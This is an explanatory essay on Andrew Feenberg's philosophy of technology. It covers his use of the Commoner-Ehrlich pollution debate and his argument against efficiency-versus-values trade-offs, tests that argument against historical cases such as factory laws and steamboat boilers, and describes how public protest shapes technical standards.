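# Andrew Feenberg on environmentalism as a model for the politics of technology

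## Technical codes and the debate between Commoner and Ehrlich

Andrew Feenberg (born 1943) is an American philosopher of technology. He studied under Herbert Marcuse, the Frankfurt School thinker who argued that capitalism had shaped the design of modern machinery as well as its ownership. Feenberg taught at San Diego State University before moving to Simon Fraser University in Vancouver. He sets out most of his theory in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), *Alternative Modernity* (1995) and *Questioning Technology* (1999). A later collection, *Between Reason and Experience* (2010), opens with a revised version of a paper he published in 1992, so the core of his position has remained fairly steady.

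In *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg calls environmentalism "the single most important domain of democratic intervention into technology". The book also discusses AIDS patients who demanded access to experimental treatment, and computer users who brought human conversation onto networks that engineers had built for data. One chapter covers a debate from the environmental movement's early days. In 1971 and 1972, the American biologists Paul Ehrlich and Barry Commoner argued publicly over whether the United States was ruining its environment because it had too many people or because it had adopted the wrong production methods.

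In *Do We Need a Critical Theory of Technology?*, a reply to his critic Tyler Veak, Feenberg gives a reason for philosophers to care about this quarrel. He thinks technology is becoming a public issue in much the way the environment did, when people came to see separate causes such as population control, pollution control and nuclear protest as parts of one problem. Commoner and Ehrlich disagreed about what that problem was.

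### Five terms

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops along one fixed line to which society must adapt. Feenberg (1992), in *Subversive Rationalization*, splits it into two theses. The first is that technical progress passes through a single sequence of necessary stages. The second is that social institutions must adapt to the requirements of current technology. Feenberg argues that technology could have improved along more than one path, though he does not deny that later machines can be better than earlier ones. Against the second thesis, he cites the Victorian factory owners who insisted that industry needed child workers and a long working day. Parliament restricted both, and the factories adapted.

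The *neutrality thesis*, which looks like the opposite view, is that technologies are mere means and should be judged only by their efficiency. Many socialists have believed this and wanted to take factories from their owners, keep the machines, and run them democratically. Feenberg's counterexample is the Soviet Union, which nationalised its industry, copied Western management techniques, and left its workers with as little say as before.

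Feenberg opposes both views with *underdetermination*, the thesis that technical reasons alone do not select one design. Several workable solutions usually exist, and people's purposes, which often change along the way, help decide among them. He takes his example from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. Early bicycles came in two designs, a fast, unstable one with a high front wheel for sportsmen and a slower, safer one with equal wheels for transport. The two coexisted for years. The high-wheeler looks like a clumsy ancestor of the modern bicycle only because the safer design won and all the later improvements were made to it.

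In industry, managers have mostly made the choices that engineering leaves open. *Operational autonomy* is their freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the workers and communities affected. For example, the assembly line raised output by controlling the pace of work and removing the skill from it, which suited firms whose employees had no stake in the product. Feenberg argues that an economy of workers' cooperatives would not have seen the line as an advance and would have looked for other ways to raise productivity. This is a conjecture about an economy that has never existed, so it is weaker evidence than the bicycle.

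A *technical code* is a standard or specification in which a social decision has become a technical requirement. The standard example is the thickness of a steamboat boiler's wall. American shipowners resisted safer boilers as too expensive, and boilers kept exploding until the government imposed safety rules in 1852. Engineers later wrote uniform boiler codes, and from then on a thick wall was part of the definition of a boiler. In his case against trade-offs, Feenberg explains how people stop seeing such a standard as a cost.

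### Two biologists and a formula

Ehrlich taught at Stanford and had become famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which he traced too many cars, too many factories and too much pesticide to too many people. Commoner worked at Washington University in St Louis and had made his name campaigning against nuclear tests. He responded in *The Closing Circle*, published in October 1971 according to Cupp (2023) in *Commoner Publishes The Closing Circle*. Commoner put the blame squarely on technology, while most scientists, according to Time magazine's review of the book, blamed some combination of population and technology.

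Both men could state their disagreement in one formula:

Impact = Population × Affluence × Technology

Affluence means goods per person, and technology means pollution per unit of goods. Multiply people by goods per person by pollution per good, and the units cancel to leave pollution. So the formula is true by definition and favours neither side. Its history is a little tangled. It usually passes for Ehrlich's, but his co-author John Holdren, in MAHB's *A Brief History of “IPAT”*, recalls that it first appeared with those letters in a critique of *The Closing Circle* which the two of them circulated in late 1971. They put it there to show what was wrong with Commoner's own use of much the same identity. (MAHB is an environmental network based at Stanford.)

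Feenberg's fullest single account of the dispute is a 1996 essay, which he reworked for *Questioning Technology* and which also exists in French. In the French version, *Le mouvement écologiste et la politique technologique* (Feenberg, 2005), he reports the figures Commoner relied on. Between 1946 and 1966, the population of the United States grew by 42 per cent, while pollution grew by 200 to 2,000 per cent, depending on the pollutant. Population therefore rose by a factor of 1.42 and pollution by a factor of 3 to 21. Dividing pollution's factor by population's leaves a factor of 2.1 to 14.8 for affluence and technology together.

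Commoner concluded that population growth had played a minor part in the rise in pollution. This is hard to dispute for the largest increases but less clear for the smallest. Because the factors multiply, taking logarithms turns their contributions into shares of a total. On that scale, population accounts for about 12 per cent of a twenty-one-fold rise in pollution and about 32 per cent of a threefold rise.

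The arithmetic also cannot separate affluence from technology. If Americans had doubled their consumption per head over those twenty years, technology would have to explain almost none of the smallest rise (a factor of 1.06) but still a great deal of the largest (7.4). To blame technology in particular, Commoner needed other evidence, and he had a list of substitutions. Manufacturers had replaced soap with detergents, cotton and wool with synthetic fibres, and wood with plastics. Farmers used far more fertiliser and pesticide, and cars had grown steadily more powerful. In many of these cases, people were meeting an old need by a dirtier method. In *Ecology and Technology*, Commoner adds that the new activities were considerably more profitable than the ones they displaced. He asks whether much of the post-war economy's new wealth came from an outstanding debt to nature.

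### Diminishing returns

Ehrlich and Holdren (1971), in *Impact of Population Growth*, had already called the idea that American population was a minor contributor to environmental impact perhaps the most serious of the "questionable assertions" then going around. Their main objection was that the factors in the formula are not independent. Impact per person may rise with the number of people, so they preferred to write I = P · F(P), where F is the impact per person. F rises with population if diminishing returns dominate and falls if economies of scale do. They thought that industry in a country like the United States had already used up most of the economies of scale.

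Their example was food. Good soil gives a high yield with little fertiliser, but it is limited. Once the population passes a certain size, farmers have to plough poor land as well, which needs a great deal of fertiliser, and that fertiliser ends up in the water. A modest rise in population could then cause a very large rise in pollution, and Commoner's comparison of 42 per cent with 2,000 per cent would prove nothing.

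This argument is logically sound, but poor farmland gives no reason to expect an effect as large as it requires. For a 42 per cent rise in population to cause a threefold rise in pollution by itself, pollution would have to grow as roughly the third power of population, so that doubling the population would multiply pollution nearly nine times. For the twenty-one-fold rise, the power is almost nine, and doubling the population would multiply pollution about four hundred times. Ehrlich's case did not, however, require population to be the only cause. Science for the People's *Ecology for the People*, an attack from the left on both men, quotes his review of *The Closing Circle* on the need to tackle overpopulation and excessive affluence at the same time. Feenberg somewhat simplifies Ehrlich's position by presenting population as the factor that decides everything.

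Commoner challenged the example itself. American farmers were not short of land, and at the time of the debate the government was paying them to leave fields idle to keep farm prices up. Farmers who could plant only part of their land had good reason to use fertiliser to get the highest possible yield from that part. The diminishing returns were therefore the result of a price policy. Feenberg finds Commoner more convincing because the limits that people actually run into depend on so many social arrangements. The reply is strong for the United States around 1970, but it would not work for a country that had already ploughed every usable field, and Feenberg does not say how far he would extend it.

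### Halving the smog in Los Angeles

A government that wants to halve the smog in Los Angeles could halve the population, and with it the number of cars. It could instead halve each car's emissions or replace half the cars with public transport. These options are equivalent in the formula, because halving any one factor halves the product. Feenberg uses the example to show how much the formula leaves out, such as the moral difference between requiring smog-control devices on cars and forcing families by law to stop at one child.

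Commoner had called this a political choice between social control over private acts and social control over social processes. Feenberg builds on this distinction. He observes that a movement concerned mainly with population has few political options, because it is hard to demonstrate against babies. It can appeal to each couple's conscience or ask the state to intervene, and Ehrlich's early programme alternated between the two. In 1968 he endorsed a scheme of "triage" for food aid under which India would probably have received nothing, and he defended making aid conditional on birth control as coercion in a good cause. Three years later, in *How to Be a Survivor*, he rejected letting people starve and called for massive aid, though he still expected coercion to be necessary. Many Black Americans saw a threat in these ideas, and Feenberg thinks the movement's advertising, which offered birth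 control as a remedy for street crime, gave them reason to.

Businesses saw an opportunity in the emphasis on individual action. Starting in 1971, the American Can Company expanded an anti-litter campaign to cover the whole environmental crisis, under the slogan that people start pollution and people can stop it. The advertising, which Feenberg puts at hundreds of millions of dollars, was meant to turn public attention from factories to personal habits, and he thinks it largely worked.

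Feenberg argues that determinism connects these positions. Ehrlich could treat population as the thing to control only because he took the technology as given. As late as 1990, he defined overpopulation by how a place's present inhabitants behave, and he dismissed as hypothetical any other people who might live there with better technology. Feenberg replies that this behaviour includes a particular economy and its machines, and that holding these fixed settles the political question in advance.

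### The bomb as a model

Scientists had tried a politics of survival once before. After 1945, veterans of the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, found that the public listened to physicists more than it ever had. Some of them used this attention to argue that humanity must now put survival above class and nation. A few wanted to share nuclear secrets with the Soviet Union if it would renounce the bomb. Others wanted the United States to hand its arsenal to the United Nations. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, agreed in 1946 that there could be no lasting peace without a world government.

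None of it happened. Fear of destruction raised the stakes of the rivalry between the powers instead of ending it. The idea of world government was also compromised. Feenberg recounts that by the end of the 1940s, scientists worried that a world state would have a non-white majority were proposing to weight the votes in favour of rich white nations.

Ehrlich revived the model, even in the title of his book. He too hoped to unite people through fear and to give scientists authority that matched the crisis they had discovered. He offered Commoner a compromise to present in public while the experts settled their technical differences in private. Commoner, who had taken part in the earlier movement, refused. He argued that the costs of cleaning up would fall on some people more than others, and that a show of unity among scientists would only hide this. Ehrlich complained that there was no sense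 in provoking opponents.

Feenberg rejects the comparison between industry and the atomic bomb because of a difference in the technology. The bomb is a single invention, and some of its consequences have no easy technical remedy. Industry is a huge collection of designs, which engineers can rework to solve different problems. They can add a filter to a car's exhaust without changing what the car is for, but making a bomb harmless would defeat its purpose. Where redesign cannot help, somebody has to impose restraint. The comparison supports the same conclusion about industry only if one assumes that industry also comes in just one form.

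He does not claim that the danger is small. His essay concludes that trying to end history is still an action within history, carried out by people with their own interests. Humanity cannot yet act as one body for its own survival, so an environmental crisis gives nations and classes a new setting for old conflicts. A movement that forgets this will end up preserving the existing distribution of power in the name of saving humanity.

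Engineers can rework industry, but Commoner's position does not settle which changes they should make. Legal Planet's *Barry Commoner's Instructive Errors* (2012), published just after his death, objects that technologies do not come already sorted into good and bad. Chlorofluorocarbons, one of Commoner's targets, came into use in the 1930s as a safe replacement for dangerous refrigerants. They were thought harmless until the 1970s, when chemists worked out that they destroy stratospheric ozone. Nuclear power is even harder to judge, because its effect on the environment depends on what a country would burn without it; the piece's author opposed it in the 1970s but cautiously favoured it by 2012. A similar difficulty applies to fertiliser, which Commoner disliked. In 1968 Ehrlich's most hopeful scenario had 500 million people dying of hunger within a decade, which did not happen partly because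 farmers in poor countries adopted fertiliser along with high-yield crops.

Underdetermination requires only that alternatives exist, so this objection does not refute it. The objection gives more reason to doubt public pressure, since the design people push for may turn out to cause unforeseen harm, as chlorofluorocarbons did.

### What Commoner missed

Feenberg's own criticism of Commoner concerns who would lead the environmental movement. Commoner, a socialist, expected workers to lead it. He reasoned that pollution cuts costs for a while. At first nature absorbs the damage, and the savings ease the conflict between employers and employees because both benefit. Later the harm falls mostly on workers, who breathe the air on the factory floor while the owner has air conditioning and a house in the suburbs. Commoner therefore thought that workers had the strongest interest in reform and would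 see this once the harm reached them.

Workers did not support Commoner's programme in the numbers he needed. Feenberg regards this failure as a reason to doubt the whole approach, because nobody can infer what a class will think from what would be good for it. Workers facing an unfair share of the cost may fight for a fairer one, or they may just as well oppose all environmental spending. He points to the American labour movement's campaign for shorter hours in the 1930s, which ended with workers choosing more goods over more free time. Commoner's cleaner old technologies also used more labour for the same output, so workers whose wages rose with productivity had reason to prefer the new ones.

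Commoner held that people want what a product does for them, such as clean clothes or a way to get to work, and would lose nothing if they got it in a less polluting form. Feenberg thinks this misreads how people consume. A car gets its owner to work, but it also confers prestige and sexual glamour, which a bus does not. Commoner's programme asked Americans to change their idea of a good life, but he offered only scientific arguments and no account of how they would come to do so. He was so opposed to the politics of personal lifestyle that he avoided talking about culture at all, and his opponents took over the cultural symbols.

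Feenberg fills the gap with cultural change. If people came to count clean air and safe water as part of their own well-being, they would pursue them as readily as they now pursue cars, without preaching or coercion. He thinks small gestures like recycling matter more than the amount of material recycled suggests, because they change the people who make them. He grants that Commoner later came to this view through his work with recycling campaigns and the movement against toxic waste. But Feenberg does not supply a mechanism strong enough to produce the change needed. Commoner estimated that rebuilding American industry would take most of the country's capital investment for at least a generation, which is much harder to agree to than recycling.

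Still, the point about well-being changes what Commoner and Ehrlich were arguing over. When Commoner said that the same wants could take a less polluting form, Ehrlich mocked him for redefining affluence. Ehrlich equated wealth with the current standard of living, so he thought saving the environment required giving some of it up, and he looked for allies among people ready to do that. By 1990 he was writing that the quality of life depends partly on how useful goods are, whatever their quantity, which is close to the position he had mocked.

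## The argument against a trade-off between efficiency and values

Ehrlich's belief that a cleaner environment had to mean less wealth is one version of what Feenberg calls *trade-off theory*, the view that environmental quality requires sacrificing economic goods. In his 2003 lecture *Values and the Environment*, Feenberg finds the same theory among opponents of environmental regulation, who differ from Ehrlich mainly in how much wealth they would give up. He traces it to Bernard Mandeville, who wrote in the early eighteenth century that London could not be prosperous without filthy streets and that people who wanted a virtuous nation must be ready to eat acorns.

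Feenberg revised the lecture in 2010 as *Incommensurable Paradigms*, but the argument hardly changed. It starts with a household budget, where buying a big television may mean putting off a ski trip. This is a real trade-off because the buyer has defined both options and nothing else changes in the meantime. Economists call the second condition *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal"), and Feenberg accepts it for most short-run decisions.

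Feenberg argues that all else does not stay equal over decades. Laws, prices and machines change, and a rule that blocks one way of making something may push engineers towards another that serves both efficiency and the values behind the rule. It is as if someone who chose skiing over a television then won the television in a ski race. He sees the assumption that all else stays equal for that long as a return to determinism.

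Feenberg adds that a design can only be efficient at achieving some purpose, so people who disagree about what a machine is for cannot settle their disagreement by measuring its efficiency. Some options also stop being treated as economic choices. Most people do not count the money they could earn from prostitution as a loss, because they would never consider it, and New Yorkers do not think of Central Park as land they are failing to sell. He thinks people likewise stop treating a well-established safety standard as an economic trade-off.

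Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on the gains and losses from a proposed rule and compares the totals. Feenberg agrees that it can help a government choose between particular policies, but he objects to treating it as a general philosophy of the environment, from which people conclude that too much regulation must impoverish society.

### Ten hours or twelve

Feenberg's first historical case is the British debate of 1844 on factory labour. As he tells it, Lord Ashley wanted to protect women and children for moral reasons, especially the importance of motherhood. Sir James Graham objected, citing rising prices, foreign competition and the requirements of the machinery. Feenberg admits that Graham was vague about the machinery, so he illustrates the point with a later American photograph by Lewis Hine, which shows a girl of about ten in a cotton mill, standing before machines her own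 height. Those machines did require child workers. Yet the industrial countries phased out child labour and kept getting richer. Adults worked more intensively with machines that suited them, while children went to school and entered the workforce later with more skill. The idea of childhood also changed, and people in rich countries no longer regard the absence of child workers as an expense.

The parliamentary record, Hansard's *Hours of Labour in Factories*, shows a narrower dispute. Graham was the minister in charge of the factory bill, which would cut children's working day from eight hours to six and a half. Ashley wanted a ten-hour limit for women and young people; the bill allowed them twelve. Graham told the House that it was not deciding whether children should stop working in factories. The Act that passed that year lowered the minimum age for factory work from nine to eight, according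 to Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts*.

Graham argued on economic grounds that mills had to replace their machinery every twelve or thirteen years and could not recover its cost if the working day were one-sixth shorter. He also cited a factory inspector's estimate that a ten-hour day would cut wages by 25 per cent. Another member read out a calculation by the economist Nassau Senior, who imagined a mill that ran for eleven and a half hours a day and produced £115,000 of goods a year. In his calculation, the first ten hours of each day replaced an outlay of £100,000, the next half-hour paid for wear on the machinery, and the last hour produced the £10,000 profit, so cutting an hour from the day would eliminate the profit.

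Senior wrongly held the outlay fixed. A mill that runs for less time uses less cotton, and it pays less in wages if its workers are on piece rates, as Graham said they generally were. If the outlay consists of cotton and wages and falls in proportion to output, the profit drops to about £8,700. This is a good example of wrongly keeping all else equal, although correcting it takes only arithmetic and no new technology.

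One member, John Stuart Wortley, anticipated Feenberg's reply when he said that opponents had predicted ruin before the previous Factory Act, yet manufacturing had flourished. Graham believed that the Act had done a great deal to stimulate better machinery, so he was hardly a determinist. But he feared that owners would run the new machines faster and push out older workers. Feenberg also says that work became more intense, but he does not count this among the disadvantages of the reform.

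Feenberg considers the rival explanation that new technology made children unprofitable and the law merely confirmed the change, but he dismisses it as too simple. Economic historians have found more support for it than he allows. Galbi's *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (1994) reports that children's share of the workforce fell significantly before any effective legislation. Early mills had relied on children because adults without factory experience were not very productive, but this reliance lessened as experienced adults became available. Clark Nardinelli, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), attributes the long-term decline to technology and rising incomes. However, the Bochum page, citing Nardinelli, reports that the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the 1833 Act, so the law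 may have sped up the decline.

In *Child labour and industrialization*, You and Tertzakian (2025) argue that neither the new technology nor the early Factory Acts quickly reduced children's factory employment. They matched children in the records of two large cotton businesses to the 1851 census and found that the census had missed a third of this employment.

Causation may even run the other way. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2005) presents a model in which new technology rewards skill, parents respond by having fewer children, and workers who compete with child labour then support a ban. If so, a country tends to ban child labour when it can already do without it, and it is no surprise that the ban costs little. The predicted ruin did not happen, which is enough to refute Graham. Feenberg's stronger claim, that regulation helped to make the country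 richer, needs evidence that he does not give.

### Steamboat boilers

After several deadly explosions in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to make steamboat boilers safer. Congress later requested a study from the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in the city, which reported in 1837. Effective federal regulation came only in 1852, and by Feenberg's count 5,000 people died in steamboat accidents in the meantime. He is interested in how the public seemed to want two things at once, with passengers buying more and more tickets while voters supported politicians who demanded regulation.

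Feenberg attributes this to a difference in purpose. Travellers wanted to arrive cheaply. Congress also had to consider the rivers' role in holding the country together, and senators from the West said that they should not have to fear for their lives on the way to Washington. Until the government decided which purpose came first, nobody could say which boiler was efficient.

The steamboat regulations have a simpler explanation. Passengers could not inspect a boiler, and no single passenger could make an owner fit a better one, so the same person could sensibly buy a ticket and vote for inspections. Economists would call this an ordinary market failure, which requires no disagreement about what steamboats are for. Congress also limited how far it pursued safety. It had to choose a maximum boiler pressure, and it left boats that carried no passengers under the older, weaker rules.

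The history is also more complicated than Feenberg's version. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, divided the number of explosions on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The annual rate averaged 17.5 explosions per billion person-miles from 1831 to 1840, 8.7 in the eight years up to 1852, and 2.3 in the eight years after. So boilers were getting safer well before the law, and the rate fell by about three-quarters after it. Projecting the old trend forward, they estimate that without the law the rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but only about 1.7 times the actual rate by 1860. On that projection, much of the law's effect was to make boilers safer some years sooner, which still saved many lives.

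Some of the earlier improvement came from devices such as the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked. Without it, the water could run low and expose the metal to the fire. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than the regulations did. Feenberg leaves out the first federal boiler law, from 1838, which had no measurable effect. It gave inspectors no criteria, and their income depended on a $5 fee from the owner. The 1852 law governed inspection and crews as well as design. It required annual pressure tests and a locked safety valve, and it licensed engineers and pilots. Some western owners, too, had wanted a new inspection system, if the government paid for it.

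Regulators also made mistakes. In *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, Bernhardt (2008) studies a controversial safety device that the Treasury introduced under the new law. He calls the episode a "failure of scientific technology" in his subtitle.

The explosions continued after Congress acted, although Feenberg said in 2003 that they "abruptly ended". The rates that Langlois and colleagues give for 1860 work out to six explosions and about 110 deaths on the western rivers. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, grossly overloaded with released Union prisoners, blew up near Memphis and killed well over a thousand people. In the 2010 version of the essay, Feenberg says only that the accident rate fell dramatically, which the data support. Private firms then took up some of the safety work. Design World describes a boiler insurance company, founded the year after the *Sultana* disaster, whose inspectors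 became a major influence on safety.

### An asthma attack for $25

Feenberg's environmental example concerns the future rather than the past. He says one study of the Clean Air Act valued an asthma attack at $25 ($32 in the revised essay). The lower this figure, the weaker the case for cleaner air. He imagines a society that treated asthma as we treat cholera and set out to remove the pollution that contributes to it, whatever an attack might cost. Manufacturers would stop making parts for polluting equipment. All later improvements would go into clean equipment, which would eventually be better in other respects too.

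American law already does this in part. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality standards that protect health, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them. Asthma is still a subject of economic controversy, because industry and government argue about cost when they decide how to meet the standards and how soon.

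The clean equipment could catch up on price. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an old device costs 100 and a clean one 115, and that engineers cut the price of whatever they are still working on by 5 per cent a year.

| Year | Old device, no longer improved | Clean device, improved | Old device, if engineers had kept improving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 115 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 109.3 | 95 |
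| 2 | 100 | 103.8 | 90.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 98.6 | 85.7 |

After three years the clean device is cheaper than the old one, but someone who buys one device a year will have paid 28 extra by then and will not recover it until the purchase in year six. The last column is a bigger problem for Feenberg. If engineers would otherwise have kept improving the old device, the clean one will always be 15 per cent more expensive than what people could have had. Moving research from one design to another removes the trade-off only if the new design has more room for improvement.

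Feenberg argues that efficiency and values need not conflict, drawing on *concretization*, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term for a design in which one structure serves several functions. Simondon's example was the air-cooled engine, whose fins carry away heat and also stiffen the cylinder. *Incommensurable Paradigms* applies the idea to car exhausts. Carmakers first met pollution controls in ways that used more fuel, but electronic fuel injection later reduced both emissions and fuel use. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg gives the electric car as a case that reconciles environmentalists and commuters. Its motor drives the wheels and also recovers energy when the car slows down, and the car has no exhaust.

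The electric car supports his point about time especially well, since battery packs became roughly 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and the early 2020s. But the car also creates new conflicts, for example with people who live near lithium mines. Engineers can look for a concretization, but they may not find one. Feenberg writes that "usually better designs are found" without counting the cases where they were not. His examples, the reforms of child labour, boilers, childbirth and AIDS treatment, are all successes that most people now approve of, so a reader cannot use them to estimate how often regulation succeeds.

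### Costs that nobody notices

Feenberg observes that once engineers have settled a boiler code, nobody lists the price of the thicker wall separately or compares it with a cheaper boiler that might explode. Breaking the code is a crime, and people who follow it do not feel they are giving anything up. He therefore thinks it misleading to tell Americans they spend $100 billion a year on environmental protection, as if they could have the money back. Much of it goes into things they take for granted, such as safe water. He thinks social wealth depends on whether people can satisfy the desires they actually have.

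He is right that this money is not sitting in an account, but people can bear a cost for years without noticing it. For decades, American cities required new buildings to have a minimum number of parking spaces. Planners treated the numbers as technical, and tenants who owned no car helped pay for the spaces through their rent. The economist Donald Shoup calculated what the rules cost, and many cities have since dropped them. The parking rule was a technical code by Feenberg's definition, and one reason to re-examine it was that people had stopped noticing its cost.

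Feenberg's own criticism of industry depends on hidden costs. Commoner's debt to nature was such a cost when factories polluted and hardly anyone kept track of the damage. If a cost disappears when people stop noticing it, then pollution had no cost before environmentalists drew attention to it. Feenberg partly concedes that unnoticed costs are real when he says that economists can usefully warn people about dangers they do not know of, such as smoking. There is no good reason for economists to warn people about such dangers but not about expensive rules.

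The title of the revised essay suggests another defence. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution work within "incommensurable" frameworks, which have no common measure. Feenberg thinks something similar is true of technology before and after a major change of values. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, notes that philosophers use the word for a jumble of loosely related ideas, and Kuhn's concerns theories of the natural world rather than values. People can judge that a small pay rise is not worth losing a friend, even without a common unit for money and friendship. So even if no price for an asthma attack makes sense, we can still ask what a cleaner factory costs and whether it is worth it.

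### What the measurements show

Economists have tested a claim close to Feenberg's. In the 1990s Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt firms to innovate, and that the savings may exceed the cost of compliance. The weak form of this *Porter hypothesis* is that regulation increases some kind of innovation, and the strong form is that it leaves firms better off. Feenberg's argument depends on something like the strong form, though over a longer period and for society as a whole.

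The weak form has good support. In a 2016 study, Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared firms in the European Union's carbon market with similar firms whose plants fell outside its rules. The market raised low-carbon patenting among the regulated firms by as much as 10 per cent, and their other patenting did not fall. Because these firms held few of Europe's low-carbon patents, the market increased the European total by only about 1 per cent.

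Evidence on the strong form is mixed. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) used nearly 1.2 million observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993 to compare polluting plants under stricter and looser air-quality rules. Stricter rules were associated with a 2.6 per cent fall in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs a plant uses. Correcting for price changes and plant closures raised the estimate to 4.8 per cent, or about $21 billion a year. But Dechezleprêtre and two colleagues reported in 2023 that the European carbon market had cut emissions by around 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012 without harming the regulated firms' economic performance. Permits were cheap for much of that time and firms received most of them free, so this was a weak test of whether regulation harms firms.

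Feenberg could call twenty years of lower productivity a transition, but he never says how long a transition may last, and without a limit no measurement could count against him. The losses also fall on particular people, so Commoner's workers had some reason to hesitate. Reed Walker (2013) followed workers in American industries that came under stricter air pollution rules and found that the average worker lost earnings equal to about 20 per cent of a year's pay, with nearly all of the loss falling on those who left their firm.

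The productivity studies leave out the health effects of air pollution. When these are counted, cost-benefit analysis, a method Feenberg distrusts, gives its strongest support to regulation. The EPA's first full study of the Clean Air Act, published in 1997, put the benefits from 1970 to 1990 at about $22 trillion and the direct costs at about $0.5 trillion. Its 2011 study of the 1990 amendments estimated that by 2020 they would bring benefits of about $2 trillion a year at a cost of $65 billion, and even its low estimate of benefits was three times the cost.

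Asthma attacks hardly affect these totals. About 85 per cent of the benefits in the 2011 study come from preventing early deaths due to fine particles, and the agency valued each death avoided at several million dollars. Feenberg can fairly object that such a figure is a rough convention, but the benefits would exceed the costs even at a tenth of that value. If the agency had declined on principle to put any price on a life, the comparison would have left out most of the benefits but still counted the $65 billion in costs.

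## How public protest changes technical design

Before economists could compare the costs and benefits of the Clean Air Act, people had to demand cleaner air and get a law passed. Feenberg thinks such demands mostly come from people outside the technical professions. In *Critical Constructivism*, he describes how a demand raised in protest becomes part of an engineer's specification.

### From complaint to specification

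Public protest over a technology nearly always starts after it is in use, because until then few people have a reason to hold an opinion about it. The people it harms may have nothing in common except that they drink from the same pipes or live beside the same road, so they seldom match an electoral district, and technical questions rarely decide elections anyway. A scandal or a breakdown can turn them into what Feenberg calls a public, which lasts about as long as the issue does and acts mostly outside elections.

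Environmentalists mix everyday and scientific language. They say that a river is healthy or dying, as if there were a way it ought to turn out. Feenberg calls this language Aristotelian, because Aristotle thought that things have potentials which they normally realise. A chemist can describe a river full of dead fish as precisely as a living one, and chemistry provides no basis for preferring either. But experts also know what people mean by a healthy river and can express it in quantities. American regulators, for instance, often require about 5 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre, since many fish struggle with less.

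Feenberg calls words such as "health" and "security" *bridging concepts*. Protesters use them to state a grievance, and engineers can use them to set a target. The engineers then change the design, people live with the result, and any harm that remains can lead to new protests.

Feenberg's main example is Flint, Michigan, a mostly Black city whose state-appointed managers switched its water supply to the Flint River in 2014 to save money. Residents noticed the colour and smell of the water, and a scientist who was helping them found lead in it. The scientist tested for lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, while the residents saw it as an invader that threatened their children's brains and a symptom of racial discrimination. Feenberg argues that they could still work together because they were talking about the same lead.

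The scientist's part was larger than this account suggests. Lead in water has no colour or smell. The discolouration came mainly from iron, because the city had not added the chemical that stops pipes from corroding. The same mistake released the lead. So the residents were right that something was wrong, but they could not have known the water contained lead without a test.

Feenberg's account of Flint ends before the public's demands became a technical specification. Residents and environmental groups sued, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required the city to replace its lead pipes. In 2024 the EPA ordered most American water systems to replace theirs within about ten years. It also lowered the concentration of lead at which they must act from 15 parts per billion to 10. A laboratory can now check the demand for safe water against that threshold, but the threshold does nothing about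 the discrimination, which was a large part of the complaint.

Feenberg gives a second example in *Technology, Culture and Critical Theory*, a 2023 interview by McCarthy and Feenberg. He says the public wanted cleaner air in cities, but the car industry refused to act until legislation forced it to. Automotive engineering textbooks now include the public's concern. In the 1940s, people in Los Angeles complained of stinging eyes. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit then showed that sunlight makes smog out of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, much of which came from cars. In 1970 Congress required cuts of 90 per cent in the main exhaust pollutants. Manufacturers said they could not meet the deadline and won some delays, but most cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters.

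An elected legislature played the decisive role here, which is in tension with Feenberg's other remarks in the interview. He doubts that public intervention in technology should have permanent institutions of its own, such as citizen juries, in which a panel of ordinary people hears evidence and makes a recommendation. He thinks technical work is too specialised and takes too long for this. He has more faith in protests, lawsuits and boycotts. These probably did matter for clean air, since some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. But lawsuits need courts and laws to sue under, so Feenberg's argument against adding new panels leaves his model depending heavily on existing institutions.

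### Protests that disappear

Once engineers turn a public demand into a technical standard, their students learn the standard without learning who fought for it. Feenberg calls these forgotten struggles the *technological unconscious*. A safety standard for tyres, for example, reflects the value people place on life, but hardly anyone thinks about this until manufacturers violate the standard on a large scale.

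Feenberg argues that the public looks more foolish than it is because reasonable protests end once their demands are met, which leaves mostly bad ones among current controversies. The protest over clean air ended when carmakers met its demand. Doctors cannot accept what opponents of vaccination say, so that protest continues, and he expects people to be complaining about vaccines fifty years from now.

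This effect could be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public makes ten technical demands a year, five sound and five mistaken. Experts adopt each sound demand after five years, while each mistaken one stays in dispute for fifty. Eventually, 25 sound demands and 250 mistaken ones will be in dispute at any time, so ten out of eleven disputed demands will be mistaken, even though half of all the demands were sound.

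The calculation depends on experts adopting the sound demands and nobody adopting the others. Feenberg told McCarthy that medicine would never take up the anti-vaccination movement's ideas. Medicine has not, but the American government partly has. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025 and dismissed every member of the government's vaccine advisory committee. In January 2026 his department cut the list of vaccines it recommends for all children. The American Academy of Pediatrics rejected the change and kept its own list. In Feenberg's model, experts translate a demand before it becomes a rule, but this demand became a rule without that step.

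Feenberg is also too quick to say that the public no longer needs to deal with the car industry over pollution. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that could cheat emissions tests. Its engineers had certainly read the textbooks, but that did not prevent the cheating. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg names Volkswagen as a company that profited from its autonomy at the public's expense, so he knows that standards must be enforced.

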